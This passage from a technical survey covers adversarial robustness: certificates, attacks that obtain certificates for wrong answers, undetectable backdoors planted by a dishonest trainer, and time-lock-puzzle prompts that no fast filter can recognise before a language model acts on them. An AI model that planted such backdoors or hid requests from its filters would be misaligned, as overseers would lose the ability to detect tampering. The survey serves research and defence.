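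These claims would be less surprising if a slow classifier were much easier to build than a fast one. That is possible in principle, but Tramèr doubts it, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computation, and his construction needs no extra data. He attributes most of the inflated claims to inadequate testing. The designers of most of the 14 detectors had tried only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

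The theorem's proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it, so the proof does not apply to the stop sign under that measure.

### Why a certificate needs no detector

A deployed classifier receives one image $x'$ and has no access to the clean image $x$ that it may have come from. If a sound method certifies $x'$ with radius $R'$ and the clean image lies within that radius, the attack has changed nothing:

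$$\|x - x'\| \le R' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad F(x) = F(x').$$

The defender does not have to know whether $x'$ is clean or altered. The argument requires only a limit on how much the attacker could have changed the image. That limit has to come from the threat model because the certificate cannot provide it.

In the earlier smoothing example, the clean photograph of a stop sign had a certified radius of 1.16. Under the smoothing formula, moving an image by some distance lowers its radius by at most that distance, ignoring sampling error. If an attacker moves the photograph by 0.5, the received image still has a radius of at least 0.66, which is large enough to cover the clean photograph. If the attacker moves it by 0.8, the received image may have a radius of only 0.36, which is too small to do so. The answer is still "stop sign", because 0.8 is within the clean photograph's certified radius,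 but the defender cannot confirm this from the received image alone. To guarantee that every answer can be confirmed on arrival, the defender needs clean images whose radius is at least twice the distance the attacker can move them.

A defender can also use certificates as a detector, by answering only when the received image has a certificate of some required radius. If the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5 and the required radius is 0.5, every answer matches the classifier's label for the clean image. Tramèr proved that half the radius is enough when the clean image also has a certificate of that size. Suppose both images have a certified radius of 0.25 and lie 0.5 apart. The image halfway between them lies within both certificates, so all three images must have the same label. But the system rejects every clean image without such a certificate, even if the classifier would have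 labelled it correctly.

A classifier certified at distance $\varepsilon/2$ can serve as a detector at distance $\varepsilon$, so a proof that no detector, however slow, could work at $\varepsilon$ would also rule out a robust classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. Defeating ten detectors does not prove that none can work, and researchers have already built provable detectors. Tramèr cites one from 2021 that achieved 37% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. For 37% of test images, it provably either rejects or correctly labels every version altered within that limit. The certified classifier he compares it with reached 39% at 4/255, so the factor of two holds in practice too.

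Tramèr adds that his theorem is less informative about certified defences than about untested detectors. A defender with unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every image in the perturbation set, so it would be unsurprising if slow methods certified more images than fast ones. The theorem does not suggest that either task is impossible.

### Certificates for wrong answers

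The most serious objection to certificates is that an attacked input can have one too, which Cullen and colleagues state as Theorem 1 of their position paper. A certificate of size $\varepsilon$ at an input could be for the correct class or an incorrect one, so its existence alone does not show whether someone has attacked the input.

A certification method checks how the network classifies images close to the one it receives. If an attacker has altered an image of a stop sign so that it lies deep in a region the network classifies as "speed limit", the network also classifies the surrounding images as "speed limit", and the method certifies that answer. The certified radius is then a lower bound on the distance from the altered image to the nearest image that gets a different answer, which may be the correct one.

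*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that attackers can do this deliberately. Its Shadow Attack drops the usual limit on distance. Instead, it penalises changes that are rough, that shift the overall colour or that affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting smooth patterns of light and shade can be very large in total while the image still looks natural. To obtain a certificate from a smoothed classifier, the attack searches for a change that makes the classifier assign the same wrong label to noisy copies of the image. In one case, a photograph of a black swan received the label "hook" and a large certified radius.

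On CIFAR-10, the less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier gave an answer. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural ones. The attack was weaker on ImageNet, where attacked images averaged 0.38 and natural ones 0.61 at the same noise level, though it tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels. As Ghiasi and colleagues point out, all these certificates were technically correct, because the attack had moved each image further than the certified radius.

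Certificates can also help an attacker find adversarial examples. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses certificates to choose the size of its steps. If the current image has a certified radius of 0.4, no smaller step can change the answer, so the attack takes a longer one. Once the answer has changed, the attack uses the certificate for the wrong answer. An adversarial image with a radius of 0.3 can move almost 0.3 back towards the clean image and remain adversarial, which makes the change smaller and harder to notice. The attack produced the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%.

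They conclude that defenders should keep certificates and class scores secret. Secrecy would slow an attacker who can see only the outputs, but an attacker who has the weights and knows the certification method can compute the certificates. In either case, the attack finds adversarial examples only outside the certified region, so it makes the search easier but doesn't make any certificate false.

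#### How far Theorem 1 supports the charge of "security theater"

Theorem 1 is correct, but a certificate may still be evidence of whether an image is clean or attacked, even though either kind can receive one. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of clean photographs and 20% of attacked ones receive a certificate. A certificate would then triple the odds that a photograph is clean. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. Their caution is justified, because on CIFAR-10 the Shadow Attack's images tended to have larger radii than clean ones.

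The position paper concedes that if the attacker's budget is too small to move an image beyond the certified radius, the attack does not change the network's answer, even though the defender still cannot tell whether anyone altered the image.

A certified answer may still be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes on a test set, where the correct labels are known, but the certificate for a new, unlabeled photograph cannot show whether the answer is right.

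Whether certificates are "security theater" therefore depends on how people use them. They would be theater in the position paper's sense if an operator saw the word "certified" beside a photograph and took it as proof that nobody had tampered with the image. A manufacturer claims only what has been proved if it says that, for 60% of the test photographs, the network answers correctly and no change smaller than a stated size can alter its answer.

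Cullen and his co-authors answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the language of guarantees may make users complacent and lead them to neglect other defences. This is plausible, but the position paper reports no study of how users interpret certificates. Its closest parallel comes from privacy research, where scholars have warned that formal guarantees can turn into advertising. Theorem 1 shows that a particular interpretation of certificates would be mistaken, but showing how common that mistake is would take evidence about users.

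The position paper also suggests that only the absence of a certificate currently provides reliable, actionable information. This is good advice when the defender cannot limit the attacker, because a system can send uncertified photographs to a person for review. It is too pessimistic when a limit on the attacker is credible. Many clean photographs also lack certificates, so a missing one is weak evidence of an attack.

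### Guarantees through declining to answer

All these guarantees require a limit on how far the attacker can move an input, and real attackers often ignore such limits. For example, spammers may lay a large coloured rectangle over an explicit image to get it past a filter. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that holds for any inputs, including ones chosen by an attacker with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the classifier, provided the classifier is allowed to decline to answer.

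In this setting, the defender trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. The attacker then takes $n$ natural test inputs and replaces any number of them with inputs of their choice. The defender sees the whole altered batch, without labels, before deciding which inputs to answer. The defender must see the batch first because otherwise an attacker who found a single input that $h$ gets wrong, and that the defender would answer, could submit it a million times.

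The Rejectron algorithm looks for a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. Wherever the two disagree, the system declines to answer. Rejectron repeats this until no remaining classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a chosen share of the batch.

- **Few errors.** The true rule is one of the classifiers that Rejectron can choose, and it agrees with $h$ on every training example. If $h$ were still wrong on too many of the answered inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and Rejectron would not have stopped.
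- **Few honest inputs declined.** Rejectron never declines a training example. Honest test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it is unlikely to decline many of them.

The size of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of the batch that gets a wrong answer and the share of the original honest inputs that the system would decline are each at most

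$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For a simple family with $d = 10$, a million training examples, a million test inputs and $\delta = 0.01$ (figures assumed for illustration), both shares are at most about 2%.

The theorem assumes that the correct label depends only on the input, that the rule for it does not change between training and use, and that this rule belongs to the chosen family of classifiers. It also assumes a program that always finds the classifier in that family with the fewest errors on any labelled data. Ordinary neural network training does not guarantee this. The main theorem covers problems with two possible labels, though a variant that ignores the training labels extends to more.

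The VC dimension of a family of neural networks is typically at least about as large as the number of weights. With an assumed $d$ of one million, the formula gives an error bound of 2% only with about 190 billion labelled examples and a test batch of the same size. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data, whereas ordinary learning from a single source needs about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families no algorithm can improve on this slower rate. Label noise limits the guarantee further. If even the best classifier in the family is wrong on 2% of inputs, nobody can guarantee that errors on the test inputs and rejections of honest inputs will both stay below 5%.

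They also ran a small experiment on eight handwritten letters. The attacker took one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed. A simplified version of their method trained a second classifier to separate training images from test images, and declined to classify whatever clearly looked like a test image. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the attacked batch and declined to classify few ordinary letters. An earlier classifier that could also abstain, but did not use the unlabelled batch, got all the adversarial copies wrong.

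The guarantee is weaker than a certificate in one respect, because it applies to the batch as a whole and protects no particular input. In the example with $d = 10$, up to 20,000 of the million answers may be wrong, so an attacker who needs only one wrong answer may still succeed. The guarantee also limits rejections only for honest inputs. An attacker who alters 30% of the batch may cause the system to decline about 32% of it, and one who replaces every input may cause it to decline them all.

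## What cryptographic proofs establish about hidden attacks

For certain networks, cryptographic proofs rule out efficient detectors of two kinds of hidden attack: a backdoor that a dishonest trainer plants, and a harmful request disguised as an ordinary prompt.

### Computational indistinguishability

Imagine a tester who receives a network and has to say whether its trainer was honest. The tester runs a program $A$ that examines the network and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Honest networks $h$ and backdoored networks $\tilde h$ are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program $A$ satisfies

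$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a secret key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$ as $n$ grows. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If an efficient program labels 30% of clean networks as backdoored, it also labels almost exactly 30% of backdoored networks that way, so its labels are almost no help in telling the two apart.

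The definition covers only testers with limited computation, since one who could try every possible key would find the right one. The proofs also assume that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, such as forging a digital signature. Each proof shows how to turn a successful tester into a program that solves one of these problems. Cryptographers believe the assumption, and much of modern computer security depends on it, but nobody has proved it.

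### A loan classifier with a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier. The classifier approves or refuses loans based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and it does well when the bank tests it on applications held back from training. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds its key change the output. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which small details to alter, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves the loan. Spot checks will not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right combination of details.

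Formally, a backdoor consists of two programs. The training program produces a network and a secret key. The activation program uses the key to change any input into a nearby one for which the network gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if the networks it produces are computationally indistinguishable from those produced by the agreed training method.

How hard this is for Snoogle depends on what the tester can access. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box tester also has every weight and the training data (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

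**Signatures.** The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret signing key can sign any message and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly forge one. Snoogle takes an honest classifier $h$ and adds a signature checker to it. The new network reads its input as a main part $w$, a single bit $y$ and a string $\sigma$:

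$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To have a loan approved, Snoogle sets $y$ to the value for approval, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. Snoogle could do the same with a photograph of a stop sign. Assuming a 512-bit signature and a photograph with 3,072 colour values, the signature and the bit $y$ would fit into the lowest binary digits of 513 of those values. Each of these would change by at most one level out of 256, and the photograph would move a distance of at most 0.09.

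The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even if the bank reads the network's code, it cannot feasibly find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. A customer who has seen many altered applications cannot produce a new one either. Retraining may not help the bank, because Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors show how to rewrite any network, without making it much larger, so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. But a tester with the weights may notice the signature checker, so this backdoor is undetectable only to someone limited to querying the network.

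**Tampered random numbers.** The white-box construction applies to a particular training method, random Fourier features. This produces a network with one hidden layer, which computes

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

The trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and never adjusts them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$.

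Snoogle can run this method exactly as agreed, on the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. It draws them using a secret direction, so that adding one particular vector to any input reverses the sign of every cosine. Suppose three cosines have the values 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, with weights 1, 1 and 2. Their weighted sum is 1.5, which means "approve". Reversing the signs changes the sum to −1.5, which means "refuse".

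Even with the weights and the training data, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell the tampered numbers from untampered ones. This problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the hardness of such problems. But anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can subtract one version from the other and use the difference to alter any other application.

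Goldwasser, Kim and co-authors give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a random first layer, under a different assumption. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that both white-box results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that they left the question open for general models. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, even networks without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits,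 which ordinary training would not produce.

### A sound certifier is a distinguisher

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider an ideal training method that always returns a network with no adversarial examples. They conclude that if someone can plant an undetectable backdoor for this method, there is also a network in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient program can tell it from the robust one. They call this "a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness" and apply the reasoning to all robust training methods, including future ones.

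The conclusion holds only if an undetectable backdoor exists for the method in question, and a working certifier can rule out such a backdoor. Suppose an efficient, sound method certifies 60% of photographs at some radius for honestly trained road-sign networks, and suppose the backdoor changes a photograph by less than that radius. In a backdoored network, every photograph has an altered version within the radius that gets a different answer, so a sound method certifies none of them. A tester can run the method on ten photographs and call the network backdoored if none is certified. This test catches every backdoored network and wrongly flags an honest one with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000, so the backdoor is detectable.

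More generally, let $q$ be the share of inputs that the method certifies on honest networks, and $\alpha$ the probability that it issues a false certificate. Then

$$\Pr[\text{certificate}\mid h]-\Pr[\text{certificate}\mid\tilde h]\ \ge\ q-\alpha.$$

If this difference is not negligible, no white-box undetectable backdoor of that size exists for the training method. So where such a backdoor does exist, every efficient sound certifier must fail to certify almost all inputs, even when the network was trained honestly. This limit therefore applies to training methods whose networks may be robust but whose robustness no efficient program can verify. It does not apply to networks trained so that bound propagation or a Lipschitz bound certifies a good share of inputs, as long as the backdoor has to work within the certified radius.

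Goldwasser and her co-authors compare their work with randomised smoothing and observe that most inputs cannot meet the condition smoothing requires, because an adversarial example is sure to lie nearby. They take this as a reason to study networks that output numbers instead of classes, and do not treat missing certificates as a test for backdoors. Elsewhere they write that a dishonest trainer can undetectably backdoor a model even if the honest training method is guaranteed to produce no adversarial examples. The signature construction proves this for a tester limited to queries. If the tester also has the weights, the claim can be true only if no efficient program can confirm the guarantee.

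No efficient method that only queries a classifier through its public interface can soundly certify it at a radius large enough to contain the backdoor, because the honest and backdoored classifiers look the same from outside. An auditor who wants such a certificate needs to see the weights or control part of the computation.

The Fourier-features result does not conflict with this argument, because it does not supply a robust network and a vulnerable one that looks the same. Goldwasser, Kim and co-authors say the result holds even if the output weights come from a method that trains certifiably robust linear models. But such a method protects against small changes to the cosines, and the backdoor uses a small change to the input to reverse all of them. The honest networks may not have been robust to begin with. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find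 adversarial examples in the backdoored network that are even stronger than those the key provides. Anyone can check such an example, so the same search must work about as well on honest networks. Otherwise, it could be used to detect the backdoor.

#### A backdoor that unlimited computation cannot detect

Bogdanov and his co-authors constructed a backdoor that is statistically undetectable, so even a tester with unlimited computation can do only slightly better than guessing whether it is present. It works in deep networks whose first layer uses fixed random numbers to compress $n$ input values into a much smaller number $m$, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers. The trainer picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s and draws the first layer's random numbers so that the pattern has almost no effect on that layer's output. Adding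 the pattern to any input then barely changes the network's output.

In a small experiment with 100 inputs and 30 first-layer outputs, the planted pattern produced an output of size $3.3\times10^{-10}$. The best pattern that any of three search algorithms found without the key produced 0.13. The proof of statistical undetectability doesn't cover such an extreme setting, though Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient testers would probably still fail.

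This backdoor makes the network treat distant inputs as similar, which could help an attacker evade a system that should distinguish them. An ordinary adversarial attack instead makes the network give different answers to nearby inputs. Bogdanov and his co-authors write that undetectable tampering would make it impossible to certify the robustness of such networks, but their backdoor is compatible with a certificate that nearby inputs get the same answer.

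The backdoor can escape a tester with unlimited computation because honest networks of this type also contain pairs of distant inputs with almost identical outputs, which nobody can feasibly find. The dishonest trainer knows some of these pairs. If honest networks have no ordinary adversarial examples within a given radius, a backdoor that adds them cannot be hidden in this way, because a tester with unlimited computation could find them by searching the whole perturbation set.

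### The attacker is the trainer

All these backdoors require the attacker to control training, or at least its random numbers. A bank customer without the key gains nothing from them, however many applications he submits within a realistic search budget. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that a determined outsider can break a network the bank trained honestly. They do mean that attack tests are poor evidence about a network from an untrusted supplier, because if the honest version is robust, a signature backdoor leaves it just as resistant to every feasible attack by anyone without the key.

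A certificate doesn't depend on the trainer's honesty in the same way. If the bank uses a sound method to compute the certificate from the weights it received, no backdoor can change the answer within the certified radius. But Snoogle could still use a larger alteration, or train the network to give a favoured customer the wrong answer throughout the certified region.

### Defences that need no detection

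*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares defending a network to washing one's hands. People cannot see the germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. Likewise, a bank can treat every network it receives as if it had a backdoor.

#### Smoothing

If the bank knows roughly how far a backdoor moves an input, it can add noise on a larger scale to the input and average the network's answers. The noise can break a backdoor triggered by a signature, because even a few wrong bits make the signature invalid. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, for networks with a bounded numerical output, averaging prevents sharp differences in the answers to inputs much closer together than the noise scale, whatever the trainer did. The averaged network stays accurate if the true relationship between inputs and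 answers is smooth enough, and the bank can check its accuracy on test data.

The bank has to run the averaging itself, because Snoogle could also add a signature checker around a network it had already smoothed. The bank also has to guess how much noise to add. A trainer who knows the amount in advance can build a backdoor that uses larger changes, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. In the worst case, removing the backdoor takes so much noise that the network becomes useless on clean inputs.

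Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe another way to defeat smoothing. A trainer targeting one customer can corrupt the network's answers throughout the neighbourhood of that customer's application. This hardly affects overall accuracy, but most noisy copies of the application get the wrong answer, so the smoothed classifier gives it too.

#### Repair

Their own method avoids asking the network about the neighbourhood of the input at all. They introduce it with a faulty calculator that adds and subtracts correctly except on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks the calculator for

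$$(x+u)+(y-u),$$

with all arithmetic done modulo some fixed number, so that results wrap around. Suppose the modulus is 100 and the user wants $37+45$. With $u=88$, the calculator should give $37+88=25$ and $45-88=57$, and then $25+57=82$, which is correct. The user never asks for $37+45$ directly, so it does not matter whether the calculator gets that sum wrong.

One attempt needs three correct answers, which happens about 61% of the time. The user therefore repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. If the modulus is large enough, 501 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong majority to less than one in a million. The user never learns which sums the calculator gets wrong.

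A dishonest manufacturer could defeat this simple version by corrupting every sum that involves 37, which is only about 2% of all sums when the modulus is 100. A defender facing a malicious trainer needs each query to look like a random ordinary input. Goldwasser, Shafer and co-authors achieve this for tasks whose true answer is close to a linear function.

1. The defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the input in question. The sampling method ensures that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs.
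2. The defender asks the suspect network for its answers at both points and extends the straight line through them to the input.
3. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

A network that is accurate on most inputs will usually be accurate at both points, wherever its trainer has hidden the corrupted inputs. The defender needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables. But extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 variables, the theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit of the clean one only if the network's answers are within 0.0005 units on most inputs. For polynomials, the errors can grow much faster.

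The method assumes nothing about the network except its overall accuracy, which the defender can check on a modest random sample. But it requires the task's inputs to come from a known uniform distribution, and the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitably structured function. Goldwasser, Shafer and co-authors also proved that no repair method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has shown that photographs or language have the necessary structure. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) lists as an open question whether natural language allows this kind of randomisation "in any meaningful way".

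#### Proof of honest training

The bank could also require Snoogle to supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof must cover the random numbers used in training, since the Fourier-features backdoor can be planted by changing only those. The bank can supply the numbers itself, require Snoogle to prove that it sampled them correctly, or have several independent servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

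Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also suits a bank that lacks only computing power, because a bank that relies on Snoogle to design the training method has no agreed program to check the training against. Alam and Saalmann add that large models will need much more practical work on efficiency, and that cryptography cannot stop a participant from supplying false training data. Honest training can still produce a network with ordinary adversarial examples, so the bank would need a robustness certificate as well as the proof.

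### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to language models. A filter that rejects harmful prompts is usually much smaller and faster than the model it protects, because a filter as large as the model would greatly increase the computation needed for every answer.

Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver must square a number $t$ times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $N$, the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, extra processors do not speed this up. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can use them to calculate the result quickly.

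The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Then, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle hidden in a prompt, recover the harmful request inside and carry it out. The filter cannot detect the request because it doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

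This theorem depends on the defender having limited computation. The attacker needs little computation to make the prompt, so a larger budget is unnecessary. A filter with as much time as the model could also solve the puzzle. Ball and her co-authors reply that a defender with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then need a way to make the filter itself safe. That is a serious practical objection to slow filters, but it is not part of the proof.

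The theorem proves that such a model and such prompts exist, but not that any deployed model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior", but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often preceded real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016, through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that a filter will work with any model, but only tests of a particular filter on a particular model can show how often it fails there.

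Two further theorems cover polynomial-time filters that may be slower than the model. These require the model either to share a secret key with the malicious user or to have a public key that anyone can use to encrypt requests to it. Both resemble a backdoor, since the model has to cooperate with the attacker. Another theorem concerns filters that inspect the model's answers. For any model, there is another whose answers are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's. Neither the model nor the filter has access to that standard, so the result is most relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan.

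Ball and co-authors conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems support this as a general claim about untrusted models. The model in the main theorem carries out harmful requests, so a sound method would be right to refuse to certify it. A filter does not need to recognise instructions hidden in puzzles if the model ignores those instructions.

The main theorem also requires innocent prompts to be varied. If a bank's assistant accepts only 50 fixed questions, for example, the bank can reject any prompt that isn't on the list. This would block every hidden request, but the assistant would be little more useful than a page of frequently asked questions.

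## Whether every useful architecture must be breakable

The cryptographic proofs concern networks and prompts that somebody built to hide an attack. The common argument depends on a broader result: every accurate classifier, whoever trained it, has adversarial examples close to most of its inputs. Mathematicians have proved this only for data that spreads widely over the space of possible inputs.

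### A theorem about points on a sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved the simplest version for inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. A classifier divides this surface into regions, one for each label. Choose a label $c$ whose region covers at most half the surface, and draw a random input $x$ from class $c$. With probability at least

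$$1 - V_c\left(\frac{\pi}{8}\right)^{1/2}\exp\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\right),$$

the classifier either mislabels $x$ or gives a different label to some point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, measured along the surface. The number $V_c$ measures how tightly the class is packed. It is the highest density of the class anywhere on the sphere, divided by the density of an even spread over the whole surface. A class that fills the whole sphere evenly has $V_c = 1$, and one that fills half of it evenly has $V_c = 2$.

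In the proof, the labels other than $c$ together cover at least half the sphere. Of all regions that cover half, a hemisphere has the least surface within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. In high dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, so nearly all of it is within a short distance of any hemisphere. Almost every point labelled $c$ is therefore close to a point with another label. The points labelled $c$ that are farther than $\varepsilon$ from every other label make up a tiny share of the sphere, and at most $V_c$ times that share of the class's inputs can lie there.

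With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a distance of about 5.7 degrees, the exponential is $e^{-4.995}$, or 0.00677. Multiplying by $(\pi/8)^{1/2}$, which is about 0.627, gives 0.00424. The guarantee is then

$$1 - 0.00424\,V_c.$$

For a class that fills the sphere evenly, at least 99.6% of inputs are mislabelled or have an adversarial example within 0.1.

Suppose instead that one class fills the northern hemisphere and another the southern, and that a classifier makes no mistakes. Here $V_c = 2$, so at least 99.2% of points lie within 0.1 of a point with the other label. The classifier is right to label that nearby point differently, but the point still counts as adversarial because the theorem's definition covers any nearby point with a label other than $c$. The difficulty in this example comes from the task, so a perfect human judge would face it too.

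### How concentrated data empties the bound

The guarantee weakens as the class becomes more concentrated. It falls to 57.6% at $V_c = 100$ and reaches zero at a $V_c$ of about 236. A class can be this concentrated without looking narrow. In 1,000 dimensions, a cap extending from 4.8 degrees north of the equator to the pole contains about 1/236 of the surface.

A slightly wider gap allows a perfectly robust classifier. Suppose one class fills the region more than 5.7 degrees north of the equator and the other fills the region more than 5.7 degrees south. Each covers about 1/1,300 of the surface, so $V_c$ is about 1,300 and the formula gives a negative number. Classifying each input by its hemisphere is always correct, and no change shorter than 0.1 can move an input across the equator. The dimension and the distance are the same as before, and the only difference is an empty band between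 the classes, which looks thin but contains more than 99.8% of the surface.

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 occupy a cube instead of a sphere. For straight-line distance, Shafahi and colleagues proved a lower bound of

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{\exp(-2\pi\varepsilon^2)}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U_c$ is again the highest density of the class relative to an even spread. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 3,072 values in a stop-sign photograph varied evenly and independently, but over only half its range. Then $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the bound would be empty for every change shorter than about 18. The certified radii in the published results above run from 0.14 to 3. Real photographs are probably much more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

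The bound is weaker still for an attacker who may shift each pixel value by up to 8 levels, and guarantees nothing even if the images fill the cube evenly. Shafahi and colleagues also give a tighter version for labels that cover a small part of the cube. If ten equal classes fill the cube, this version guarantees mistakes or adversarial examples for about 13% of the images in at least one class. They found sets that nearly match their bounds for this kind of attack, so the bounds cannot be improved much.

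Shafahi and colleagues showed that images can have more pixels without becoming harder to defend, although many researchers had blamed the fragility of image classifiers on the number of pixels. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the size of the unavoidable adversarial changes grows in step with the image. They also found that classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, were far easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class over more of the space of possible images.

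"Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?" calls the question in its title "ill-posed". Every task has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. The paper suggests that the limits for complex images "may be far worse than our intuition tells us". Its theorems do not establish this, because the answer depends on $U_c$, the maximum probability density of class $c$, which nobody can measure without knowing the exact distribution of real photographs.

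### Gaps between real image classes

The distance between classes is easier to measure than their density. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured it in four image collections and found that it was much larger than the changes attackers usually make in experiments. They proved that whenever such a gap exists, a classifier can be both robust and accurate.

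A simple version of the argument uses a classifier that returns the class of the nearest genuine image. Suppose any two genuine images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. If an attacker changes a genuine image of a stop sign by less than $r$, the result is less than $r$ from the original and more than $r$ from every genuine image of a speed limit sign, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues obtain the same guarantee by rounding a function whose slope is at most $1/r$ near the data. They also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the collections.

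The classifier in this argument needs every genuine image, including those it has not yet received. A developer has only a training sample, and a new photograph of a stop sign may lie closer to a training image of another sign. The distances measured in a finite collection could also shrink as people add photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the practical difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and stresses the amount of training data. Schmidt and colleagues had already shown that robust training can need significantly more examples than ordinary training, according to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

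*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2023) defines a classifier as robust if a random input has at most a small probability $\delta$ of having a wrongly labelled point within $\varepsilon$. It proves that if such a classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated, with nearly all its probability in a region of small volume. Concentration is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same small region, so the regions must also be far enough apart.

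### Stable networks that training does not find

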